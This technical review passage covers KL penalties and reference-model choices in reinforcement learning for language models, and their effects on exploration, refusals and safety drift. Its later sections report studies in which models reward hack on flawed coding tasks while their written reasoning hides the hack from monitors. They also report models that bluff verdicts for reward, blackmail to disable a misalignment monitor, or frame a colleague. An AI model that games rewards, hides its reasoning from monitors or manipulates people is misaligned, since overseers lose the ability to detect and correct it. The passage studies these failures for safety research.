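The explanation in *BroRL* is that when training raises the probability of the correct answers in a group of samples, correct answers outside the group can lose probability. Larger groups miss fewer correct answers. The gains from larger groups are small, at most about two points, but they suggest that too little exploration had become a bottleneck that resets couldn't remove.

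Resetting the reference model didn't preserve all of the starting model's abilities either. Wu and colleagues counted more questions that the second version of ProRL could no longer solve than questions it had learned to solve.

### Resets, lower β and gradient regularization

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) most directly compared resetting the reference model with using a weaker KL penalty, in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using a large reward model in place of human judges. They reset the reference at fixed intervals and kept training in each round after the reward had leveled off.

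Resets raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1% for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, from 68.5% to 76.4% for a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, and from 54.1% to 70.2% for a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model didn't benefit, with a win rate of 82.5% before and 82.0% after.

On the smaller Pythia model, resets worked better than any value of β that Ackermann and colleagues tried, which suggests that a reset does more than weaken the penalty. This agrees with Huang and colleagues' view that the route matters, but Ackermann and colleagues explain it differently. They argue that a reward model's errors often form narrow peaks, where a slight change in the policy changes the reward a lot. A large gradient is a sign of such a peak. In their runs, the gradient spiked after each reset and shrank late in the round. As it shrank,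 the reward model became more accurate on the policy's own summaries.

They then penalized large gradients directly, maximizing

J − γ · ‖∇J‖²,

where J is the expected reward and γ sets the weight. To estimate the effect of the second term, the code computes the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it and computes the gradient again. In one set-up this raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which hardly matters when generating the responses takes 7.4 seconds.

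The next table gives percentage win rates for Qwen2.5 models trained on general instructions for 500 or 1,000 steps. Ackermann and colleagues tuned each method's strength separately for each model size.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| Fixed KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 |
| Gradient regularization, no KL | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

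Resets have no consistent advantage over a fixed penalty here, so the large gains on summaries may depend on the task. Gradient regularization did best at every size, and it also helped with a rule-based mathematics reward. On the hardest fifth of question categories, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached about 15% accuracy after 250 steps with or without gradient regularization. By step 1,000, accuracy was 16.2% with it and 14.3% without it.

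Gradient regularization isn't a form of anchoring, because it uses no reference model and doesn't limit how far the policy moves. Its theory also assumes continuous actions, whereas a language model produces discrete tokens. Ackermann and colleagues warn that gradient regularization could favor a reward error that forms a broad plateau instead of a narrow peak.

### A reference that follows the policy

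Instead of jumping at each reset, the reference can move a little at every step. In *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026), the reference's parameters are an exponential moving average of the policy's:

new reference = η · old reference + (1 − η) · policy.

When η is 1 the reference never moves, and when η is 0 it is the policy from one step earlier. The equations of Zhang and Ba also explain why a fixed reference makes learning stall. Consider a single direction in parameter space and assume that the reward pushes steadily along it. Let α be the learning rate, g the push from the reward, and λ a measure of how strongly the model's output responds to changes in that direction. The gap between the policy and the reference then settles at

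α·g / (1 − η + α·β·λ).

With a fixed reference, this is g/(β·λ). At that distance the penalty cancels the reward's push, and the policy stops. With a moving reference, the gap also settles, but the policy and the reference keep moving together. Their speed is

(1 − η) / (1 − η + α·β·λ)

times what it would be with no penalty. If η = 0.99 and α·β·λ = 0.01, the policy moves at half speed. It takes twice as long to cover any given distance, but it can go as far as the reward pushes it. A moving average therefore controls the rate of drift and leaves the total unlimited.

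In mathematics, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 53.9% on OlympiadBench with the method, compared with 50.8% with GRPO. The gains were larger for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that answered questions with a search engine. Its accuracy on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, rose from 29.7% to 45.8%. These results reflect two changes, because Zhang and Ba also replaced GRPO's KL estimate with one that sums the exact terms for the most likely tokens and estimates the rest by sampling.

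### Anchoring to the best checkpoint

A developer could also wait until the policy's performance peaks and use that checkpoint as the reference. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *ARMOR* with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Under DAPO, the model's score on AIME 2024 peaked after 140 steps and then fell, although the share of training problems it solved kept rising. The checker was accurate throughout, so the score probably fell because the policy had learned habits that worked on the training problems but failed on new ones.

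When training resumed from the peak, KL coefficients (β) of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the decline. A coefficient of 1 stopped the decline but also stopped learning. Using the original base model as the reference made performance deteriorate quickly.

A possible reason is that raising β reduced the reverse KL drastically but the forward KL much less, as measured after 100 further steps. The policy rarely produced text that was unlikely under the reference model, but it had stopped producing much of the text that the reference model would generate. *ARMOR* attributes this to the reverse KL's tendency to concentrate the policy on a few high-probability regions. That can't be the whole explanation, because the paper's main runs used k3 in the loss and so penalized the forward KL. But this loss applies token by token, so it can't preserve the later steps of a line of reasoning that the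 policy no longer generates.

The proposed remedy restores such text by including one correct solution written by the reference model in each group of responses. The method also replaces the policy in the clipped ratio with a mixture of the policy and the reference, which lets the probabilities of tokens that the reference favors change more before clipping removes their gradient. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.01 under the sampling policy and 0.5 under the reference. With an ordinary upper limit of 1.2 on the ratio, the token loses its gradient when its probability reaches 0.012. With a mixture of 90% policy and 10% reference, its probability can rise to about 0.023.

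| Model | Steps | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO at its peak | 140 | 37.1% | 15.2% |
| The same, continued with ARMOR | +200 | 43.0% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, DAPO at its peak | 70 | 37.0% | 28.1% |
| The same, continued with ARMOR | +220 | 48.1% | 34.5% |

The researchers picked checkpoints by their AIME 2024 scores, so the AIME 2025 scores are the fairer measure. Resetting the reference every 80, 120 or 160 steps gave a higher peak than never resetting it. Even an anchor made of actual solutions limited the policy once the policy had improved beyond it.

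Ma and colleagues still use the first model, but to correct the policy's answers. They give it the question and the answer, and ask it to fix mistakes while copying everything else word for word. If the corrected answer earns a higher reward, the policy trains on it. A good answer comes back unchanged and adds almost no constraint. With this method, the reward and the KL from the first model both kept rising, and training didn't collapse as it did in the unconstrained run.

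On four sets of programming problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way scored on average 30.8% higher, in relative terms, than one trained with DAPO alone. But as a policy improves, the first model's corrections more often make the policy's answers worse. The training code discards those corrections, so the constraint is likely to weaken when the policy has moved furthest.

### Entropy collapse

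The entropy of a policy measures how evenly it spreads its probability. For one token it is −Σ π(y)·ln π(y), which is 0.69 nats for probabilities of (0.5, 0.5) and 0.33 for (0.9, 0.1). In entropy collapse, this value falls toward zero during training. The policy then writes nearly the same response to a given prompt every time, which leaves GRPO almost nothing to learn from.

A reverse-KL penalty works against this, because it contains the entropy:

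KL(π || ρ) = −entropy of π − Σ π(y)·ln ρ(y).

When the reference is (0.5, 0.5), the cross-entropy term of the KL is always 0.69 nats, so the penalty equals the entropy the policy has lost. A policy of (0.9, 0.1) has a KL of 0.37 nats. If the developer resets the reference to that policy, the KL drops to zero, and the penalty then discourages a return to (0.5, 0.5) as well as further narrowing.

A long run with resets therefore needs another source of variety. The second version of ProRL uses clip-higher, the raised upper clipping limit from DAPO, to encourage exploration. But high entropy doesn't keep a policy close to its starting model, because the policy can spread its probability evenly over responses that the starting model almost never produced.

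### Long runs without a penalty

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study which choices matter as runs get longer. Their recipe, ScaleRL, has no KL term, and neither did the version of GRPO they started from. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 7,400 steps and a larger mixture-of-experts model for 7,100, about 3.5 times as long as ProRL.

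They describe progress with an S-shaped curve. The fraction of the eventual gain that a run has achieved after using an amount of compute C is

1 / ( 1 + (C_mid/C)^B ),

where C_mid is the compute needed for half the gain and B sets the steepness. For the smaller model, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. RL without a reference model can therefore stay stable for thousands of steps. It doesn't follow that every such recipe will, since some of the alternatives they tried became unstable much earlier.

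The study compared loss functions, numerical precision, ways of averaging the loss and several other choices, but not KL penalties. Computing the model's final layer at higher precision raised the predicted ceiling on the pass rate from 0.52 to 0.61. Whether a small penalty or periodic resets would have raised or lowered that ceiling is unknown. The curves also track only the pass rate on held-out mathematics problems. That rate can keep rising as predicted while the model's behavior on other prompts moves steadily away from the starting model's.

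## Anchoring to a safety-trained reference

A KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model, so the behavior it preserves depends on which model is the reference. With a safety-trained reference, the policy stays near the refusals and manners added after pretraining, whereas a pretrained base model would keep it near ordinary text prediction.

Suppose a base model refuses a certain harmful request 40% of the time and its safety-trained version refuses 98% of the time. If we count only whether a response is a refusal, a policy whose refusal rate has fallen back to 40% has a KL of 1.68 nats from the safety-trained model and zero from the base. A policy that still refuses 98% of the time has a KL of 0.81 nats from the base. A developer who starts RL from the safety-trained model but uses the base as the reference is therefore penalizing the policy for keeping its higher refusal rate.

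The KL penalty helps preserve a safety-trained reference's faults as well as its safe behavior. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that any KL penalty creates a trade-off between the penalized reward and the rate of bad outputs. If the reference responds harmfully 5% of the time and a harmful response lowers the reward by 1, the reward-tilted reference still responds harmfully 4.5% of the time at β = 10 and 1.9% at β = 1. At β = 0.1, the rate is about two in a million. Consistent with this, the penalty made a visible difference in the paper's experiments at a coefficient of 10 but hardly any at 1 or 0.1.

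Some safety recipes also change the reference model between training rounds. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses the supervised fine-tuned model as the reference in the first round and the previous round's checkpoint in each later round. As with any reference reset, the new reference includes any lapses the previous round introduced.

### Prompts outside the training set

The KL penalty covers only the policy's responses to the training prompts. If those prompts are all mathematics problems, the loss includes no harmful requests, whichever model is the reference. Anchoring to a safety-trained model therefore mostly preserves how that model writes up mathematics, and two policies with the same KL on mathematics may refuse harmful requests at very different rates.

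If the RL prompts also included harmful requests, and every response to them earned the same reward, the optimal policy on those prompts would be the reference model. The KL penalty would then directly counteract any loss of refusals.

### Bounds on safety drift

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, tried to prove that RL with verifiable rewards preserves safety. They group a model's responses to a prompt into "token paths", each with a fixed success rate g and a fixed safety rate s. At the optimum of the penalized objective, they show, average safety changes by no more than

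|Cov(s, w)| / E[w], with w = exp(g/β),

where the covariance and the average are both taken under the reference model. Their proof actually gives an equality. It's the same identity that describes how tilting changes true quality, with safety in place of quality.

For example, suppose a reference model answers a programming request in two ways. A quick approach, used 20% of the time, passes the tests in 90% of cases and is secure in 50%. A careful approach, used the rest of the time, passes in 30% of cases and is secure in 90%. At β = 0.2, the optimal policy uses the quick approach 83% of the time, and the share of secure answers falls from 82% to 57%. If the two approaches were equally secure, that share wouldn't change.

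That last case is an instance of Cho and colleagues' second result, that safety doesn't drift if it is statistically independent of success. They expect well-designed verifiable rewards to achieve this, for instance by giving no reward outside the target task. But safety and success have to be independent on the prompt in question. On a mathematics problem nearly every response is harmless, so independence holds trivially and is not evidence about harmful requests. On a harmful request, a constant reward does make the reference optimal, but only if the request is among the training prompts.

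Independence can also fail on the training task itself. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained models to judge whether a program was correct. A model received a reward of r for reporting a bug with a working counterexample, and b for answering "correct", which the checker didn't verify. On a buggy program, a model whose counterexamples work with probability p gets an average reward of pr if it tries to find the bug, and b if it answers "correct" (which they call bluffing). With p = 0.735, r = 1 and b = 0.9, bluffing gets the higher average reward, 0.9 compared with 0.735.

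Across seven conditions, including logic puzzles and a test of when to admit not knowing, no run with pr/b above 1 ended in wholesale bluffing. Most runs with pr/b well below 1 did, unless training improved the certificates fast enough. Too large a reward for the honest verdict caused a different error. At pr/b = 3, two code models called about half of the correct programs buggy. Bottman and Oblomkov compared payoffs, not KL coefficients, and their results show how much a verifiable reward alone can affect honesty.

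For cases without independence, Cho and colleagues offer a worst-case bound, in which the change in average safety is at most √χ², the square root of the chi-squared divergence of the optimal policy from the reference. To see how much this guarantees, take the limit of small β with pass/fail rewards, where the optimum is the reference conditioned on success. If the reference succeeds with probability p, every successful response becomes 1/p times as likely, so χ² = 1/p − 1 and the bound is

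√(1/p − 1).

Safety rates lie between 0 and 1, so this bound is informative only if it is below 1, which requires p to exceed one half.

| Reference success rate p | Bound from Cho and colleagues | Largest change actually possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 3.00 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 9.95 | 0.99 |

The last column is 1 − p, the share of probability that conditioning moves. A small change to the proof, measuring safety as a deviation from its average, halves the bound and makes it informative whenever p exceeds 0.2. But developers use RL mainly on problems the model often fails. On those problems, even the exact limit allows safety to disappear almost entirely.

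### Harmful responses after RL on mathematics and code

Cho and colleagues also compared six models trained by RL with verifiable rewards, and two trained by SFT, to their starting models. They tested the models on 1,418 harmful prompts from five sets, covering hate speech, controversial topics, physical safety and general harm. An automatic classifier judged whether each response was harmful. On average, the rate of harmful responses fell by 3.2 percentage points after RL and rose by 24.8 points after SFT.

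The average hides a split. Pooling the five sets by size gives the following rates of harmful responses, in percent.

| Starting model | Training | β | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | RL, mathematics | Not reported | 26.0 | 28.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RL, mathematics | Not reported | 59.8 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RL, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 0.0001 | 59.8 | 39.4 |
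| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL, code | Not reported | 14.5 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL, mathematics | 0.0001 | 14.5 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RL, mathematics | 0.001 | 9.8 | 13.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | None | 9.8 | 25.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | None | 9.8 | 44.1 |

The whole improvement comes from the two runs that began with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gave harmful responses most of the time before RL. In the other four RL runs, the rate of harmful responses rose by 0.6 to 4.0 points. Most of these increases are small, but on BeaverTails, the largest prompt set, the 32-billion-parameter model went from 9.9% to 15.7%, well outside the sampling error. For the three models instruction-tuned before RL, which is the case a safety-trained reference is meant for, "slightly worse" describes the results better than "maintained or improved".

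RL still did much less damage than SFT, though the resulting models weren't equally capable. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the 32-billion-parameter model solved 13.3% before training and 16.7% after RL, a gain of one problem. The SFT models reached 60.0% and 53.3%. A run that changes a model's abilities so little might also leave its refusals mostly intact.

The type of training data also affects how well refusals survive fine-tuning. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned seven chat models on harmless data, without RL. Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset, weakened refusals in all 21 runs that trained a small set of added parameters, and compliance with harmful requests rose by a median of 22 points. Single-task datasets mostly changed compliance by a few points, except in one 13-billion-parameter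 model, where grade-school mathematics problems raised it by 23 to 35 points. SFT can therefore often preserve refusals too, which weakens Cho and colleagues' conclusion that verifiable rewards are responsible for preserving them.

Cho and colleagues did not test the effect of the KL penalty, because they never varied β on the same model. They used β = 0.0001 for their 7-billion-parameter runs and 0.001 for the larger model. They also stopped training early, which limits drift by itself. With coefficients this small, on-policy RL's tendency to stay close to its starting point could explain the results as well as the penalty could.

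The starting model can also protect refusals, whatever the value of β. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) describes safety training as a filter on exploration, because GRPO can reinforce only what the model generates. Each run in the paper sampled about 3,000 responses, so a behavior that the safety-trained model shows once in 100,000 responses has only about a 3% chance of appearing in a run. The filter isn't dependable, however, because the paper found that safety training reduced harmful behavior in some environments and increased it in others, depending on their design.

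### Search agents

Standard refusal tests can miss damage that appears only when a model uses tools. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (Yang, Padarha and colleagues, 2025) trained instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models of 3 to 32 billion parameters to answer harmless factual questions with a search engine. After training, the models' refusal rate on plain harmful requests had changed by at most one percentage point.

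But when the prompt led the models to search before they could refuse, the RL-trained models issued a series of harmful queries, while the original instruction-tuned models more often turned the request into a harmless search, such as one about the legal consequences. A query safety score fell by up to 69.6% relative to the instruction-tuned models. It dropped with both PPO and GRPO, and more with GRPO.

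Yang and colleagues trace this to the reward. Queries that closely match the question tend to find the answer, so RL strengthens the model's tendency to search for exactly what the user asked. This is useful for factual questions, but it carries over to harmful requests, which were never in the training data. The objective they give includes a KL term toward a reference model, but they compare models before and after RL, not different penalty strengths, so we can't tell how much a larger β would have helped.

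They did test a more specific remedy. Before RL, they found a direction in the instruction-tuned model's activations that separates harmful searches from harmless ones. During training, they ran each query through a frozen copy of that model and reduced the reward in proportion to how far the activations pointed in the harmful direction. Query safety returned to the starting model's level with little loss of accuracy, even though all the training questions were still harmless. A penalty along a random direction had no effect. Like a KL penalty, the method needs a frozen safety-trained model, but it restricts only one behavior and leaves the policy free to change in other ways.

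### When the pull toward the reference vanishes

Covering the right prompts may not be enough if the policy has already moved too far. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied a reward meant to discourage made-up answers, which gives 1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With λ = 4, the best policy answers whenever it has more than an 80% chance of being right.

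Training can instead make a model decline everything. If the model is wrong so often that answering every question loses points on average, the updates lower a general tendency to answer, and this also affects questions the model can solve. The KL penalty should stop the slide. But if a is the probability of answering and a₀ is the reference model's, the penalty pulls the log-odds of answering back with a strength of

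a(1 − a) · | ln[ a/(1 − a) ] − ln[ a₀/(1 − a₀) ] |,

times β. The first factor shrinks toward zero faster than the second grows. The next table shows the pull for a reference that answers 88% of the time, with the forward KL for comparison. The forward KL's pull is simply a₀ − a.

| Policy answers | Pull from reverse KL | Pull from forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 1% of the time | 0.065 | 0.87 |
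| 0.01% of the time | 0.0011 | 0.88 |

The total penalty is also limited. A policy that never answers has a reverse KL of 2.1 nats from this reference, so its penalty at β = 0.001 is about 0.002.

Che and colleagues reproduced the collapse in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that had to choose between answering and declining with its first token. They chose a mix of questions on which answering everything loses points. On 500 questions the model could solve, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten steps in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94–97% of the time. By the end, the gradients from the reward and the penalty were both practically zero. Removing the reward signal from the hard questions but keeping the penalty prevented the collapse. In one run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the model also collapsed within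 ten steps but recovered after more than 6,000 steps.

The set-up is artificial, and Che and colleagues didn't test free-text refusals. But the formula also applies to a policy that has almost stopped refusing a harmful request. A reverse-KL penalty resists the first lapses in refusal much more strongly than it restores refusals that have already disappeared.

In theory, the forward KL still pulls the model toward the reference as a behavior vanishes, but in GRPO's version nearly all of that pull comes from samples of the behavior. At a rate of 0.01%, those appear about once in 10,000 responses. The forward KL can also make a model too cautious when used to teach safety. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model to match a safer version of its own behavior. The forward KL alone led to fewer harmful responses than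 an equal mix of forward and reverse KL, but more refusals of harmless requests.

### Choosing where the penalty applies

A developer can vary the KL penalty by prompt. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) uses RL to teach a reasoning model to refuse harmful requests, and applies a KL penalty, measured from the model before safety training, only to benign prompts. The policy can then change its answers to harmful requests, while the penalty discourages it from refusing benign ones. RL for capability calls for the opposite arrangement, with a weak penalty or none on the task and a stronger one on harmful requests.

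The best evidence that the choice of prompts matters comes from SFT, not RL. It concerns emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior that followed narrow training in the insecure-code experiments. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, researchers fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned responses to about 40% of general ones. They then added a KL penalty toward the original chat model, computed only on questions from other fields, such as finance. With a strong enough penalty, the model still gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned responses to the general questions.

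Mixing in good advice from other fields worked far less well. The model still became generally misaligned even when only a sixth of the data was bad advice. The general misalignment disappeared completely only when the data included so much good advice that the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

One reason may be that a KL penalty carries more information than an example. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025), which also uses SFT, argues that training on a refusal only raises the probability of those words, whereas matching the aligned model's distribution preserves its preferences among all possible next tokens. For example, if the aligned model opens its refusals with an apology 30% of the time, training it on apologetic refusals changes it even though it already refuses, but a KL penalty on the same prompts would not change it.

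However, the penalty did not remove the tendency toward general misalignment. When the researchers continued training the narrowly misaligned models without the KL term, the models became generally misaligned. With a weaker penalty, a model could show no general misalignment until the researchers scaled up the parameter changes from fine-tuning. A clean test result under a KL penalty therefore doesn't rule out a change that becomes visible only with later training.

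In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) also used SFT for their main experiments, but they penalized KL divergence from the original aligned model on the fine-tuning examples themselves. This is convenient for a company that lets customers fine-tune its models, because it needs no extra data. The table gives the percentage of misaligned responses from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model after training on four harmful datasets.

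| Training data | General questions, no penalty | General questions, with KL | Same field, no penalty | Same field, with KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 51.6 | 25.7 |
| Legal advice | 25.3 | 2.2 | 22.7 | 8.7 |
| Medical advice | 19.8 | 1.6 | 51.7 | 35.8 |
| Security advice | 26.3 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 6.6 |

General misalignment fell by more than 90% in every case. The model also learned less of what the data taught, as we'd expect when the penalty applies to the same examples as the training loss.

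The KL penalty can block useful learning as well as bad advice. Kaczér and colleagues built an algebra task in which the symbols for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division swap meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three versions with swapped symbols. With the KL penalty, accuracy stayed at 0% or 1%, the same as before training. The penalty didn't reduce accuracy on every task. On questions in Faroese, a language the model barely knew, accuracy was 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it.

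Adding about 5% safe examples to the training data worked better overall, provided the researchers chose them well. They picked ordinary instruction-following examples to which deliberately misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the aligned model did, and left out refusals. General misalignment fell to between 0.3% and 1.5%, and the model learned both the harmful datasets and the swapped symbols about as well as with no safeguard. This selection may partly explain why mixing in data worked better here than in the medical-advice experiments.

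Another way to make the penalty less restrictive is to apply it only to certain tokens. During SFT, *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) applies the penalty only to tokens related to safety, so the rest of the response can change freely.

Kaczér and colleagues ran one small test with RL, using GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics. Accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.7% with no penalty and to 87.7% with the penalty at β = 0.1. The test did not measure whether the penalty preserved any refusals.

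## Effects of the penalty on reward hacking and on written reasoning

A KL penalty usually applies to every token a model writes, including the reasoning before its answer. Developers often have a second model, called a monitor, read that reasoning to catch misbehavior. In experiments on flawed coding tasks, the penalty did little to prevent reward hacking, but models trained with the penalty more often hacked without mentioning the hack in their reasoning.

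### Flawed coding tasks at three values of β

Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to cheat on some of its real training tasks also misbehaved in unrelated situations. Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to reproduce this with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). They trained the models on hard competitive programming problems and left three flaws in the grading set-up, each of which let a program pass without solving the problem. In the main experiments, the system prompt described the flaws and asked the model not to use them. Passing the tests earned a reward of 4, and correct formatting earned 1.

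The experiments used Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and GPT-OSS models with 20 and 120 billion, with the KL penalty weight β set to 0, 0.005 or 0.02. The models learned to hack for most values of β. In a wider sweep of β, up to 0.1, the larger Olmo model started hacking sooner when β was lower.

The penalty couldn't stop the reward hacking because the reward for passing was too large relative to β. With a 4-point difference between passing and failing and β = 0.02, the objective's target distribution multiplies the reference model's odds of passing by e²⁰⁰. GRPO's reward normalization changes that number but leaves it enormous. The models could solve almost none of the problems honestly, so passing almost always meant hacking. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found a similar result with a learned judge, training an 8-billion-parameter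 Llama model with no penalty and at four values of β from 0.001 to 0.1. According to a stronger judge, the policies exploited the training judge in much the same way at every setting.

The penalty seemed to change the reasoning. Golechha and colleagues compared runs at β = 0 and β = 0.02 for both Olmo models. With the penalty, the models more often reasoned about solving the problem and then submitted a hack anyway.

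Since this finding came from single pairs of runs, the same three researchers repeated the comparison in *Preliminary investigation*, which UK AISI published in June 2026. They counted reasoning as unfaithful when a language model judged that either the reasoning or the output, but not both, showed hacking. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo model's reasoning was consistently less faithful with the penalty across three random seeds. In one seed of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, about 70% of the reasoning was unfaithful without the penalty and nearly 100% with it. The GPT-OSS models instead learned to write two stretches of reasoning in a row, one of which described the hack.

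### The penalty as a reward on each token

UK AISI explains the effect by treating the penalty as a small extra reward for every token that resembles what the reference model would write. For the usual reverse KL, the implied reward for a token y is

β · ln[ ρ(y) / π(y) ],

where π is the policy and ρ the reference. The researchers describe their term as the one in GRPO. If their code used GRPO's standard k3 estimator in the loss, the implied reward is instead

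β · [ ρ(y) / π(y) − 1 ].

At β = 0.02, the two forms of the KL penalty are −0.046 and −0.018 for a token that the policy writes ten times as often as the reference model does. Both slightly reduce the reward for the words of a plan to reward hack, because a reference model prompted not to hack rarely writes them.

The task reward depends only on the code, so a hack earns the same 4 points whether or not the written reasoning discloses it. A penalty far too weak to prevent hacking can therefore still affect how the model reasons about it. In the AISI runs, the KL term contributed only about 2–3% of the loss.

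The explanation is incomplete because the penalty also applies to the code, and the reference model is unlikely to write an exploit after honest reasoning. Suppose the reference model plans a hack in one response out of 1,000 and writes the exploit in 90% of those responses. The table gives the KL for a policy that always hacks openly (planning the hack in its reasoning) and for one that always hacks silently (writing the exploit after honest reasoning).

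| How often the reference writes the exploit after ordinary reasoning | KL of open hacking, in nats | KL of silent hacking, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7.0 | 4.6 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 7.0 | 11.5 |

We should expect the penalty to favor silent hacks, which the written reasoning doesn't mention, mainly where a model can produce the exploit without reasoning first. UK AISI similarly expects that when a hack takes reasoning to find, the task reward will outweigh the penalty and keep that reasoning in the text. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini on tasks with known exploits, and the models could almost always find the exploits without reasoning.

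Silent hacking was easy on the Olmo tasks because the same three exploits worked on every problem. A reader of the study by Golechha and colleagues deleted all the reasoning from a trained model's responses and let the model continue from there, and it still hacked in 20 out of 20 samples. In the samples the reader checked, the model failed badly at the actual problem but implemented the hack correctly, so the reasoning had evidently stopped contributing to the hack.

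### Tests of the explanation

If the KL penalty on the reasoning stops the model from mentioning its reward hacks, the model should mention them more often when the reasoning is exempt. When UK AISI applied the penalty only to the code, the rate of unfaithful reasoning fell by roughly half, to about 50%.

That supports the explanation but doesn't account for the remaining half. In the first row of the table, a penalty on the code alone would give open hacking a KL of 0.1 nats and silent hacking 4.6, so it should strongly favor open hacks. Something other than the penalty must also encourage silence. One candidate is the drift toward common responses that Sinha and colleagues analyzed. If silent hacks are more common early in training, RL reinforces them more, and the task reward doesn't correct the imbalance.

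UK AISI also compared the KL on reasoning tokens with the KL on code tokens. Reasoning tokens accounted for a much smaller share in a run with unfaithful reasoning than in one that rewarded faithfulness. This is weaker evidence, because reasoning that never mentions a hack will resemble the reference model's reasoning regardless of why the hack was left out.

The most effective remedy was to subtract 0.5 from the reward whenever the judge found the reasoning unfaithful. Reasoning then became almost entirely faithful, even with the KL penalty in place. However, the researchers used the same judge for training and evaluation, so the policy may partly have learned to satisfy the judge. They raise a similar worry about optimizing for faithfulness directly.

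One reader also pointed out that many of the plots by Golechha and colleagues counted hacking-related terms in the reasoning, so they also counted cases where the model considered a hack and rejected it. The researchers agreed that the count can be wrong and said they used language-model judges for the important runs. The reader later asked whether anyone had compared the judge in the follow-up with human labels, and *Preliminary investigation* describes no such comparison. Random errors by the judge probably wouldn't produce a consistent difference between runs with and without the penalty, but the exact percentages depend on its accuracy.

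### Silent hacking without a penalty

Removing the penalty doesn't guarantee that a model's written reasoning will reveal its reward hacking. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters on rewards that contradicted the task, using an objective with no KL term. One reward went to responses that exceeded the word limit in the prompt. By the end of training, the models hacked in 87% of responses on average, but a monitor that read their reasoning flagged only 18% of the hacks. In the word-limit task, the models reasoned about staying within the limit and then wrote up to three times as much. In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to short phrases such as "Output code".

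The prompts may explain why these models' reasoning revealed less than Olmo's did without a penalty. The AISI prompts described the hacks, which may have led the model to discuss them. Yan and Hewitt found that models mostly reason about what is in the prompt, and their prompts didn't mention what the reward favored. They then had another model infer a description of the reward from earlier training samples, and added that description to the prompt for half the samples in a new run. The monitor's detection rate rose from 18% to 85%.

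One of the AISI runs may be another example. Golechha and colleagues trained some models on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing the hacks, then ran RL on these models without a KL penalty (β = 0). When the prompt also described the hacks, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model hacked without mentioning it.

### Misalignment after learning to hack

Golechha and colleagues also tested whether hacking led to misbehavior outside programming. In one test, the model can use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would detect misalignment. In another, it can frame a colleague for a violation to expand its own role. The table gives percentages for the most misaligned runs they reported among models that learned about the hacks only from the prompt.

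| Model | Hints about the flaws | β | Overall score | Disrupts the monitor | Frames a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Detailed | 0 | 4.0 | 1 | 18 |
| Olmo 7B | Detailed | 0.02 | 4.3 | 2 | 18 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Detailed | 0 | 4.1 | 18 | 4 |
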